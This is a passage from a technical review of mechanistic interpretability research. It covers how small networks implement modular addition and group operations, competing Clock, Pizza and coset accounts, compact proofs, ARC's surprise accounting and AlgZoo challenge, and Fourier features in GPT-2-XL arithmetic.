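### Telling the two algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues compared this network with one that had ordinary attention, using two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in a's vector and in b's vector. Both changes have the same effect in a Pizza network, which adds the two vectors, but different effects in a Clock network, which multiplies parts of one by parts of the other. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is close to 0 if the difference determines the logit, as in the Pizza formula, and close to 1 if the difference hardly matters.

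| | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

On single circles of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula also fits the logits better than the Clock formula, explaining 99% of the variance compared with 75%. The distance factor accounts for the whole gap because it is the only difference between the formulas.

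To see what determines the choice of algorithm, Zhong and colleagues blended the two designs using an attention rate, where 0 means constant attention and 1 means ordinary attention. They trained one-layer networks with random attention rates and with widths from 32 to 512. Among networks with circular embeddings, the algorithm switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as the attention rate rose, and wider networks needed a higher rate to switch. They attribute the effect of width to the growing capacity of the other layers, which makes attention less important. Design does not fully determine the algorithm, since after several tries they also found a Pizza network with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024.

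Most of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% among networks with two to four layers. In other networks the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. However, their test for circles required the four largest components of the embedding to match pure waves almost perfectly, so a component that mixed two frequencies would fail. Some of the rejected networks may therefore still add with waves.

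Other work gives more support to the idea that different networks learn a shared family of circuits. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition in which the numbers form circles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* examined a network that receives pictures of letters standing for numbers and generates a picture of the answer. The study found products of waves in this network that match the angle-sum identities.

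### From addition to permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with an associative rule for combining two elements, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for each element. Another example is S₅, which Power and colleagues used in their experiments. Its elements are the 120 rearrangements of five objects, and two rearrangements are combined by carrying out one after the other, so the order matters, unlike in addition.

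Chughtai and colleagues proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. A representation is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones. For modular addition, a representation turns each number into a rotation, and each frequency gives a different irreducible representation. S₅, the group of rearrangements of five objects, has six irreducible representations besides the trivial one, which maps everything to 1. The smallest of the six is the sign, which is 1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices.

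Writing ρ(a) for the matrix of a, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert the inputs a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply these to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹).

If c is the right answer, the last product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For rotations the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

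Chughtai and colleagues tested whether different networks learn the same algorithm on seven groups: two cyclic groups (modular addition), two symmetry groups of regular polygons, S₅, S₆ and A₅, which contains half the elements of S₅. In their main S₅ network, the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only those parts of the logits lowered the loss by 70%. They concluded that every network used the same algorithm but that the choice of representations varied with the random seed, which supported weak universality and contradicted strong universality.

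The evidence for the multiplication step was weaker. In the neurons that used the standard representation, ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately explained about 77% of the variance, and the product ρ(ab) explained 11%. Removing the product raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, so the network depended on it. But Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the ReLU neurons computed it.

### Cosets or matrices

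Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on S₅ and S₆ and found a different algorithm. It relies on subgroups, which are smaller groups within the full group. For example, the 24 of the 120 rearrangements in S₅ that leave object 1 in its place form a subgroup. Combining each of them with the same further rearrangement gives a coset, such as the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5.

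Suppose a neuron tests whether two rearrangements, applied one after the other, move object 1 to place 5. The first moves object 1 to one of five places, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on the place. The second moves the object in one of these places to place 5, and the neuron receives that place's number with the opposite sign. The two numbers add to zero exactly when the two places are the same, and object 1 then ends up in place 5.

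If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, and the network can rule out every answer that puts object 1 in place 5. If the sum is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, so another neuron with reversed signs has to cover those cases. With 25 such tests, one for each object and place, the network can identify the result without multiplying any matrices.

Almost all the neurons in 228 networks showed some concentration on cosets. In 126 of the 128 networks trained on S₅, removing the neurons that lacked this pattern did not change accuracy. Stander and colleagues also tested predictions of their account by altering the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value, which removes the need for paired neurons, lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that the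 matrix account gives no reason to expect.

They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They attributed the match between logits and traces to the number of cosets a candidate shares with the right answer. In their account, a candidate's logit rises with this number, which also correlates with the trace.

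Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts described individual neurons correctly but neither fully explained how the neurons work together. For the standard representation of S₅, they picture five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Rearranging the five objects only shuffles these vectors. A neuron assigns a number to each of the five places, and that number is the position of the corresponding vector along one direction. Each neuron with this structure uses a single irreducible representation and gives the same value throughout a coset, which are the two properties that the earlier researchers had observed.

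This description adds details that the coset account left open. Many sets of numbers would cancel when the places match, but most would not reliably give the right answer the highest score. The circuit that Wu and colleagues describe has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors, and all of these neurons measure positions along the same direction. A candidate's score then depends only on how it differs from the right answer.

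Wu and colleagues also explained why the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned the standard representation much more often than another that also uses 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest set of vectors that the representation shuffles has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Across the representations of S₅, the size of this smallest set is a better predictor than matrix size of how often networks learn each representation.

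They were more critical of Stander and colleagues' interventions. The same changes had similar effects on a network for which the coset account could not be right, so passing these tests is only weak evidence for the coset account. They tested their own account by converting it into guarantees of accuracy, and it explained only about half of their 100 networks trained on S₅. In many of the others, the direction varied between neurons or some of the pairs were missing.

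*Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how to predict which representations a network will learn, and with what probability, from its width and the strength of weight decay.

### Margin maximization

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) also explain mathematically why networks use waves and irreducible representations. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, they look for the network with the largest margin for a given total size of weights. The margin is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer on the question where this lead is smallest. This resembles the comparison behind circuit efficiency, which also relates logits to weights. The maximum margin is relevant to training because, as weight decay becomes very weak, the solutions with the lowest combined loss and weight penalty approach it.

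Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons, each of which squares its input. In any such network with the maximum margin, each neuron uses a single frequency, and the network as a whole uses every frequency.

The reason for single frequencies is fairly simple. A neuron has one list of weights for a, one for b and one for the candidate answers. Its contribution to the right answer's average lead is proportional to

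Σ_j û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j),

where û(j), v̂(j) and ŵ(−j) are the amounts of frequency j in the three lists. Suppose a neuron divides its weights equally between two frequencies. Each amount falls to 71% of what it would be with one frequency, so each product falls to 35%, and the two products together reach only 71%. Concentrating on one frequency therefore gives a larger lead for the same weights. The network needs all the frequencies for a different reason, which is to hold every wrong answer equally far below the right one.

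Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for groups including S₅, with irreducible representations in place of frequencies. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the result for addition to sums of k numbers, which need at least 2^(2k−2)(p − 1) neurons. For four numbers and p = 47, that is 2,944 neurons, and a network of that size learned neurons that each had a single frequency and together covered every frequency.

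The theory predicts the kind of feature better than the number of features. Nanda and colleagues' main network had 512 neurons, more than the 448 that the theorem requires for p = 113, but used only five of the 56 possible frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues' S₅ networks most often used two of the six representations, and none learned the largest in 50 runs. These results don't contradict the theorems, which assume neurons that square their input and an unusual measure of weight size. The theorem also requires 1,190 neurons for S₅, and Chughtai and colleagues' main network had 128. But the results do show that ordinary networks only partly match the maximum-margin solution. When Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network with the usual weight penalty, its neurons typically had about 90% of their strength in one frequency. The theorems also don't explain how training reaches the maximum-margin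 solution or how long that takes.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder strategy

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks follow the same strategy, and explain why a few frequencies can be enough. They compare this strategy to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a large modular problem into smaller ones. For example, you can add mod 91 by adding mod 7 and mod 13, because 91 = 7 × 13. If the sum leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, the answer mod 91 must be 10. Each remainder restricts the answer to a coset, and the two cosets share only one number.

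A prime p has no such factors, so its numbers do not divide into smaller cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a group of neighbouring numbers on the circle for one frequency. A neuron that follows a wave fires only where the wave is positive, so when it fires, the answer lies in a certain stretch of the circle. At another frequency the numbers are in a different order, so the corresponding stretch contains different numbers. Combining several frequencies singles out the right answer.

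They prove that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p is sufficient. If the frequencies are random, m of them give the right answer a lead of more than δ times its own score, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For example, when p = 113, four frequencies give at least a 50% chance of a lead above 10%. When the modulus is ten times larger, six are enough. The number of learned frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in Clock networks, Pizza networks and MLPs, for both prime and composite moduli. When the modulus was 66, the networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, as the comparison with the theorem would suggest.

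McCracken and colleagues also traced the difference between their result and the all-frequency networks of Morwani and colleagues to architecture. An MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embedding used every frequency. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, though they don't know why.

The idea of an approximate coset adds less than it may seem to, because any wave is positive on some stretches of its circle and negative on others, so every ReLU neuron that follows a single wave fires on approximate cosets. The claims that neurons follow single waves and that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically are more informative. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that coset-like circuits appear in networks trained on any group. They did not test the groups between modular addition and permutations, and for permutations they rely on the coset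 account that Wu and colleagues had found incomplete.

### Are Clock and Pizza networks really different?

In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, several of the same researchers (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined the inputs to the MLP neurons, analysing all the neurons with the same frequency together. They used a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and the points formed the disc produced by averaging two points on a circle. Both groups of neurons were most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza algorithm.

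The pattern held across hundreds of networks, except in an MLP that receives the two vectors side by side instead of added together. This MLP kept the two angles separate, which gives the surface of a torus, a doughnut shape in four dimensions. The disc is a flattened version of this torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest redefining universality to mean that networks learn either one universal shape or a flattened version of it. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

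That conclusion goes beyond their experiments, which used p = 59 and trained on 90% of the table, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network used p = 113 and trained on 30%. Fuentes and colleagues found that this network also departs from true multiplication at values between its 113 valid inputs, which makes a pure Clock less plausible there too. But a shared shape at the MLP's input does not mean the whole computation is the same. The networks that Zhong and colleagues compared still differed in their gradients and in how strongly the correct answer's logit depended on the distance between the inputs.

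### What a shared strategy can predict

More abstract descriptions of networks make it easier to find agreement among them, but may predict less about any one network. The approximate Chinese Remainder strategy covers both Clock and Pizza networks, so it cannot predict that a Pizza network reduced to one circle will fail on nearly opposite inputs, while a Clock network's accuracy will not depend on the distance between the inputs. Predicting where a network is likely to fail requires a lower-level description. *Math for AI safety* argues more generally that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm each has learned.

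An abstract account can still be informative if it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. One such prediction is logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies, which there is no reason to expect from a network that stored each sum separately. But the original hypothesis was that networks learn the same circuits, and agreement at this abstract level supports only a weaker one.

Wu and colleagues unified two accounts more usefully, by adding detail instead of removing it. Their vectors explain why neurons have both of the properties that earlier researchers had found, and why some representations are more common than others. The added detail also made it clear that their account failed on about half the networks, which a looser description might have hidden.

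For modular addition, weak universality has the best support, at least among networks with circular embeddings. Researchers studying a new network of this kind have good reason to look for waves, but they still have to measure which frequencies it uses and how it combines them.

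## What it takes to call a network fully understood

Nanda and colleagues described their modular addition network's algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, but their formulas leave out 79 of the 512 MLP neurons and do not explain how ReLU neurons produce the products that the angle-sum identities require.

Whether these gaps matter depends on what "fully understood" means. Researchers have since proposed much stricter tests than the ones this network passed, and even a network with only 432 weights still does not count as understood under the strictest of them.

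### How ReLU neurons double an angle

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out what the neurons do in a simpler kind of network, the constant-attention transformers where Zhong and colleagues had found the Pizza algorithm. The neurons in these networks have to double the angle of the midpoint between the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by running the network on every input, but this did not explain how the neurons do it.

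Within the group of neurons for one key frequency, each neuron has its own offset φ, an angle set by its input weights. It receives cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), scaled by the midpoint's distance from the centre, and outputs this value if it is positive. Its output weight for a candidate answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), so the offset in the output weights is twice the offset in the input weights. The group's score for c is a sum over many offsets. Such a sum approximates an integral, just as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve, and each neuron supplies one rectangle. The exact area, taken over all offsets from −π to π, is

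∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock algorithm's score times a constant. This works because cutting off the negative half of a cosine wave leaves a row of humps, and that shape contains a wave of twice the frequency. The doubled offsets in the output weights pick out this wave and cancel the rest.

Five neurons with offsets of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288° are enough to illustrate this, if we ignore the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a clock face, 1 + 3 = 4, and the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies at 60°. Three neurons fire, with outputs of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.98. Their sum, weighted for the answer 4 and multiplied by the width of a rectangle, is 0.68, close to the exact two-thirds. The hours 7 and 9 also add up to 4, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 240°. The other two neurons now fire, and the total is again 0.68.

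In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the sum differed from the exact integral by only 3–5%, depending on the frequency. They trained 150 more networks from other random seeds. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and in 78 of those 100 the output offsets closely followed the doubling rule at every key frequency. The account therefore describes about half the networks closely and many of the others roughly. It has not been extended to the original network of Nanda and colleagues, whose attention varies with the inputs, and it does not explain that network's 79 poorly fitted neurons.

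The same study weakens the case for judging an explanation by how much variance it explains. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the main network's logits and the Pizza formula only 86%, although the network averages its inputs as the Pizza algorithm does. This happens because most neurons correct for nearly opposite inputs with a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which makes the logits look like those of a Clock network. A ReLU outputs half its input plus half the input's absolute value. When Yip and colleagues kept only the absolute-value part, the ranking reversed, and the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 85%. The Clock formula's 95% fit to the original network is therefore weaker evidence for a pure Clock than it seemed, because a Pizza network can score higher on the same formula.

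### Two explanations of one small transformer

Ablation is a stronger test than fit, but two different explanations can both pass it. In February 2023 the AI researcher Stephen Casper published two trained networks and challenged others to recover the secret rules that had generated their training labels. He wanted to test how well interpretability works when researchers cannot choose the problem. The second network was a one-layer transformer that takes two numbers from 0 to 112, x and y, and answers 0 or 1. Its behaviour can be drawn as a black-and-white picture with one pixel for each of the 12,769 input pairs, and it labels 98.6% of the pairs correctly.

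Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, concluded that the network had mostly memorized the picture. They simplified it by fixing its attention at average values, which left 92.9% of its answers unchanged. They then found two filters. Each filter adds a stored value for x to a stored value for y and checks whether the total passes a threshold. The network answers 1 if both filters pass. Four lists of 114 stored values were enough to match 91.5% of the full network's answers.

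They tested this with causal scrubbing, which replaces everything an explanation treats as irrelevant with values from other, randomly chosen inputs. If the explanation is right, the answers should not change. Accuracy fell from 98.6% to 94.1%, which they considered strong support. They did not recover the labelling rule and argued that doing so from the weights would be intractable because the network had never learned it.

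The rule makes this easy to believe. It keeps a running total, adding 3 if x² is less than 200√y and subtracting 2 if y² is less than 600√x. It then rounds x^1.5 down to a whole number, takes the remainder after dividing by 8, subtracts 5, and adds the result to the total. If the total is now below −3 and x + y is less than 133, it adds 5.5. The label is 0 if the final total is negative and 1 otherwise. The term with x^1.5 depends only on x, so a network can store one value for each of the 113 possible x's and does not need to learn the exponent.

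*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* (2023) gives a different account of the same network. Each row of the picture corresponds to one value of x and follows one of six patterns, such as all 0s, or 0s and then 1s. Groups of neurons produce these patterns by pushing the left part, the right part or the whole of a row towards one answer. Four hand-picked neurons out of 1,024 were enough to match 98.7% of the network's answers. Attention also mattered more than the first account suggested. Letting two of the eight attention heads vary, instead of fixing all eight, raised the match with the full network from 92.9% to 98.9%.

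The second account also includes a transformer whose weights were set by hand to use a similar mechanism, and it matched the labelling rule perfectly. Building a network this way is a demanding test of whether an explanation is detailed enough to run. But it shows only that a transformer could work like this, and the post acknowledges that a plausible algorithm might still be the wrong one. The post also points out that if the new account is right and the old one wrong, then a wrong explanation passed causal scrubbing.

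The two accounts may be closer than this suggests. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn noticed that one of their filters tends to favour large values of y. For a fixed x, such a filter passes roughly the points to the right of some cutoff. The second account describes this as a neuron acting on the right part of a row. Casper found both solutions convincing and suggested comparing them as a case study. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), he counted the challenge as solved "with some reservations". He saw the missing rule as a warning, though not as a failure of interpretability in general. If networks often interpolate between examples, researchers should not expect to find a neat program like the one in the modular addition network. He also noted that nobody had explained why the network made its mistakes near the curved boundaries in the picture.

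### Compact proofs

A compact proof formally guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network, using an explanation of how the network works to take fewer steps than checking every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed using such proofs to test explanations. Each proof combines a program that computes a number from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. A proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations its program performs.

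They tried this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer and copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

The obvious proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. A shorter proof relies on how attention averages its inputs, which ensures that the network is right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists. For 7, 51, 20, 12, the simpler lists keep the largest number, 51, and the last number, 12, and include at most one of 7 and 20. The shortest proofs also use the explanation that attention depends mainly on a number's size. They group all numbers well below the largest and assume that the most harmful member of the group is present.

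| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |

The unexplained dimensions are the quantities that the explanation does not supply, so the proof still has to take them from the network. As their number falls, the proof gets shorter, which supports the idea that a short proof requires understanding. The guarantee also gets weaker, because a proof must hold for the worst possible values of the unexplained parts, whereas an ordinary ablation replaces them with zeros, averages or values from other inputs. The drop from 99.9% to 70.2% therefore measures how much the explanation leaves out. In line with this, proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for networks whose attention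 followed the size of the numbers more exactly.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small deviations from the explanation that follow no pattern anyone can describe. If a hundred such deviations of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 100. The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices. Simplifying the final product causes little error, but simplifying each matrix separately, which would shorten the proof, multiplies the worst-case errors until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice.

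The same problem appears in modular addition. Yip and colleagues wanted to bound the error in the neurons' sum without running every pair of inputs. The curve under the integral, restricted to the absolute-value part of the ReLU, is never steeper than 2, so a rectangle's height differs from the curve by at most twice the distance from the neuron's offset. Adding these limits takes a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons and gives a bound of 48–70%, compared with an actual error of 3–5%. In the real sum, places where the rectangles are too high cancel against places where they are too low, and Yip and colleagues did not know how to account for this with little computation. Their guarantee also covers only the neurons' contribution, not the accuracy of the whole network.

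For networks trained on group operations, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs of accuracy to choose between rival explanations. Their own explanation gave better guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did. This distinguished the explanations more clearly than interventions had. A proof cannot certify more accuracy than a network has, so a poor explanation leads to a weak guarantee or a long proof.

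### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on predicting AI systems' behaviour from their internals, supported the research on compact proofs but considers guarantees unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that a proof has to rule out every possible interaction between a network's parts, including accidental ones. Proving that there is no pattern is often much harder than assuming there is none. For instance, one can estimate that a tenth of π's digits are zeros by treating the digits as random.

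ARC proposes treating whatever is unexplained about a network as random until someone points out a pattern. The result is a mechanistic estimate, which predicts the network's accuracy from its weights without running it on sampled inputs and, unlike a proof, may be wrong.

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, made such an estimate for a transformer that outputs the largest of ten numbers. He followed the range of possible values through each step of the network, keeping ten representative values for each quantity and assuming that quantities were independent when he had no better information. He estimated that the network gives the right answer an average probability of 0.99992, and the true value was 0.99990. This match alone is weak evidence, because almost any favourable account of the network would predict a value near 1. Wu therefore added random noise to the weights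 to produce 100 damaged versions with a range of accuracies. His estimates tracked the true values for these versions, but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average.

An accurate estimate could still come from a huge calculation that explains nothing. ARC's answer is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much of a result remains a coincidence once an explanation is available. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The total has two parts:

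total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part counts everything about the network that must be a particular way for the explanation to hold. The second part is large if the result still seems unlikely given the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, the output for each of the 256 possible inputs could be TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes one bit, but an OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the total drops to about 107 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the negation of the top half. Checking this takes 15 bits for the NOT gates and 7 for the AND and OR gates. With the bit for the last gate, the total is 23 bits, and no surprise remains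 because either a statement or its negation is always true.

ARC considers a network fully understood when there is an explanation of it whose total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. Training makes some unlikely things happen, and a complete explanation should need no coincidences beyond those.

### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, applies this standard to a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The family that ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update a short list of values called the hidden state, h:

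h_new = ReLU(W_hh · h + W_hi · x)

Here x is the latest number. After the last number, a third matrix converts h into a score for each position.

The network with 10 weights has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version by hand that is always right, and in which every weight is 1 or −1. After reading x₀ and x₁, its first neuron holds x₁ − x₀ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and its second does the same for x₀ − x₁. For the list 3, 5 the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the network picks the first position. For 5, 3 they hold 0 and 2, and it picks the second.

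The trained network makes an error on about one list in 13,000. ARC showed that the difference between its two scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions contains the pair (x₀, x₁). In four of the regions, the network is right as long as a particular one of the two coefficients is larger. The other two regions contain pairs on both sides of the line x₀ = x₁, so the coefficients there would have to be equal for the network to always be right. They are equal to within about one part in 2,048, which implies an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. Measuring this error rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs, whereas this calculation takes a handful of operations.

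| What the explanation has to check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights in W_hh is larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of 4 regions | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients nearly match in the other 2 regions, at 11 bits each | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

The calculation is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization that went into the network, since training probably had to make the two coefficients almost equal. ARC is therefore "relatively comfortable" calling this a full understanding. That claim is weakened by the fact that ARC judged the amount of optimization by plausibility and did not measure it.

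Checking the regions one by one works only for the smallest networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries among the network's weights to avoid checking every region separately. The resulting estimates were about as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, and ARC believes it more or less understands this network. ARC also used the analysis to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

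The network with 432 weights has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC understands some of its neurons well. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. After the numbers 4 and 7, they hold 4 and 3. If the next number is 5, they hold 7 and 0. Three more neurons combine these values to track the largest number with one particular position left out. This is useful because leaving out a position lowers the maximum only if that position held the largest number, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

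ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and hand-built a network that is 99% accurate. But the hand-built network needs 22 hidden neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to them. Eleven of the 16 are mostly too densely connected to separate in this way. The approximation errors also accumulate, and ARC has no adequate estimate of the accuracy. The hand-built network shows how the task can be done, but it doesn't explain why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 90% or 99%.

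ARC has therefore challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, the method has to work on average across noisy copies of the network. ARC considers this easier than full understanding but would still see success as a major breakthrough.

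Readers of the announcement soon made partial progress. One described four neurons with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance in those neurons' activity, but this reader had not examined ten of the others or worked out how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number. Martin Keane found that the network's accuracy rose to 100% when every input except the largest two was set to zero, so its mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers. He also found that removing almost any neuron seriously damaged the network's performance. Once the active neurons at each step are known, the computation becomes a chain of matrix multiplications, which Keane analysed separately for different positions of the two largest numbers. To meet ARC's standard, he would still have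 to derive these patterns from the weights and use them to estimate accuracy.

No person or AI agent appears to have published a method that meets the challenge. Later in 2026, ARC launched a contest on an easier problem, estimating the average outputs of networks with random, untrained weights. In the announcement, ARC described the same task for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". ARC encouraged contestants to use language models, and many did. According to a participant who blogs as jamesrahenry, AI agents directed by humans ran most of the experiments behind nearly all the reports published near the end of the first phase. One contestant produced an 82-page report without opening a code editor.

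In that phase, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, methods based on carefully chosen samples beat purely deductive methods, which only applied formulas to the weights. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have come about fifth. Depth was part of the difficulty, since ARC's own methods had beaten sampling on very wide networks but failed as networks got deeper. The contest shows that AI agents can do much of this work, but it provides no evidence that they can explain a trained network.

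### Complete relative to a standard

The modular addition network, with more than 200,000 weights, is better understood than the AlgZoo network with 432, partly because of its task. Modular addition splits neatly into rotations, and running the network on all 12,769 input pairs gives its exact accuracy. AlgZoo's networks accept any real numbers, so their accuracy has to be estimated.

The rest of the difference comes from the standard each group uses. Nanda and colleagues set out to identify an algorithm, and by that standard "fully" is defensible for the overall method, though there is some doubt about how closely the neurons follow a pure Clock. They did not fully explain every neuron, or the network's behaviour at values between the 113 valid inputs. ARC asks for a number instead, and a few neurons with no known role can be enough to spoil it.

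Casper's transformer raises the separate question of whether an explanation has to be tidy. Under surprise accounting, it does not. ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation of a network that has memorized facts, provided that no other explanation has a lower total surprise. By this standard, the stored lists that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found could be most of a complete explanation, even though they do not reveal the labelling rule. The rule explains how the training data arose, but the network may contain nothing that corresponds to it. Neither account of the network includes a count of its surprise, so the standard cannot yet be used to choose between them.

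A single standard would require agreement on what makes one explanation simpler than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that small changes should make them worse. They rate compact proofs favourably because such proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity, though Jaburi worked on the proofs for group networks and so is not a neutral judge. They add that nobody yet knows how to obtain informative guarantees for much larger networks.

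ARC's standard also does not require anyone to understand the explanation. ARC hopes to find explanations by algorithm, and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'". An automated method could one day predict the accuracy of the 432-weight network through a calculation that nobody can follow, and the network would then count as understood in ARC's sense. By contrast, anyone who knows school trigonometry can follow the Clock algorithm, but it does not account for everything the trained network does.

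## What carries over to large language models

Most of the networks described so far learned a single narrow task. A large language model has billions of weights, learns from ordinary text and adds numbers as one skill among thousands. From the work on modular addition, one might infer four things about such models: that they add by the same algorithm, that they grok, that a circuit forms gradually behind each sudden gain in ability, and that researchers could eventually understand them completely. Evidence from language models only partly supports each inference.

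### Waves in ordinary addition

Circles can be useful to a language model even though ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, because written numbers have repeating patterns. Odd and even numbers alternate, and the last digit repeats every ten numbers, so a wave with a period of 10 can carry information about the last digit.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found such waves in GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first trained the model further on short word problems with numbers up to 260, after which it answered 99.7% of unseen problems correctly. They then measured how much each layer raised or lowered the score of every possible answer.

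For 15 + 93, some layers contributed slow waves, which favour all numbers near 108. Others contributed fast waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, which favour numbers that share properties with 108, such as being even or ending in 8. The sum of these waves peaks at 108, even though slow waves alone give 107 and 109 almost the same score and a wave with a period of 10 can't distinguish 108 from 98 or 118.

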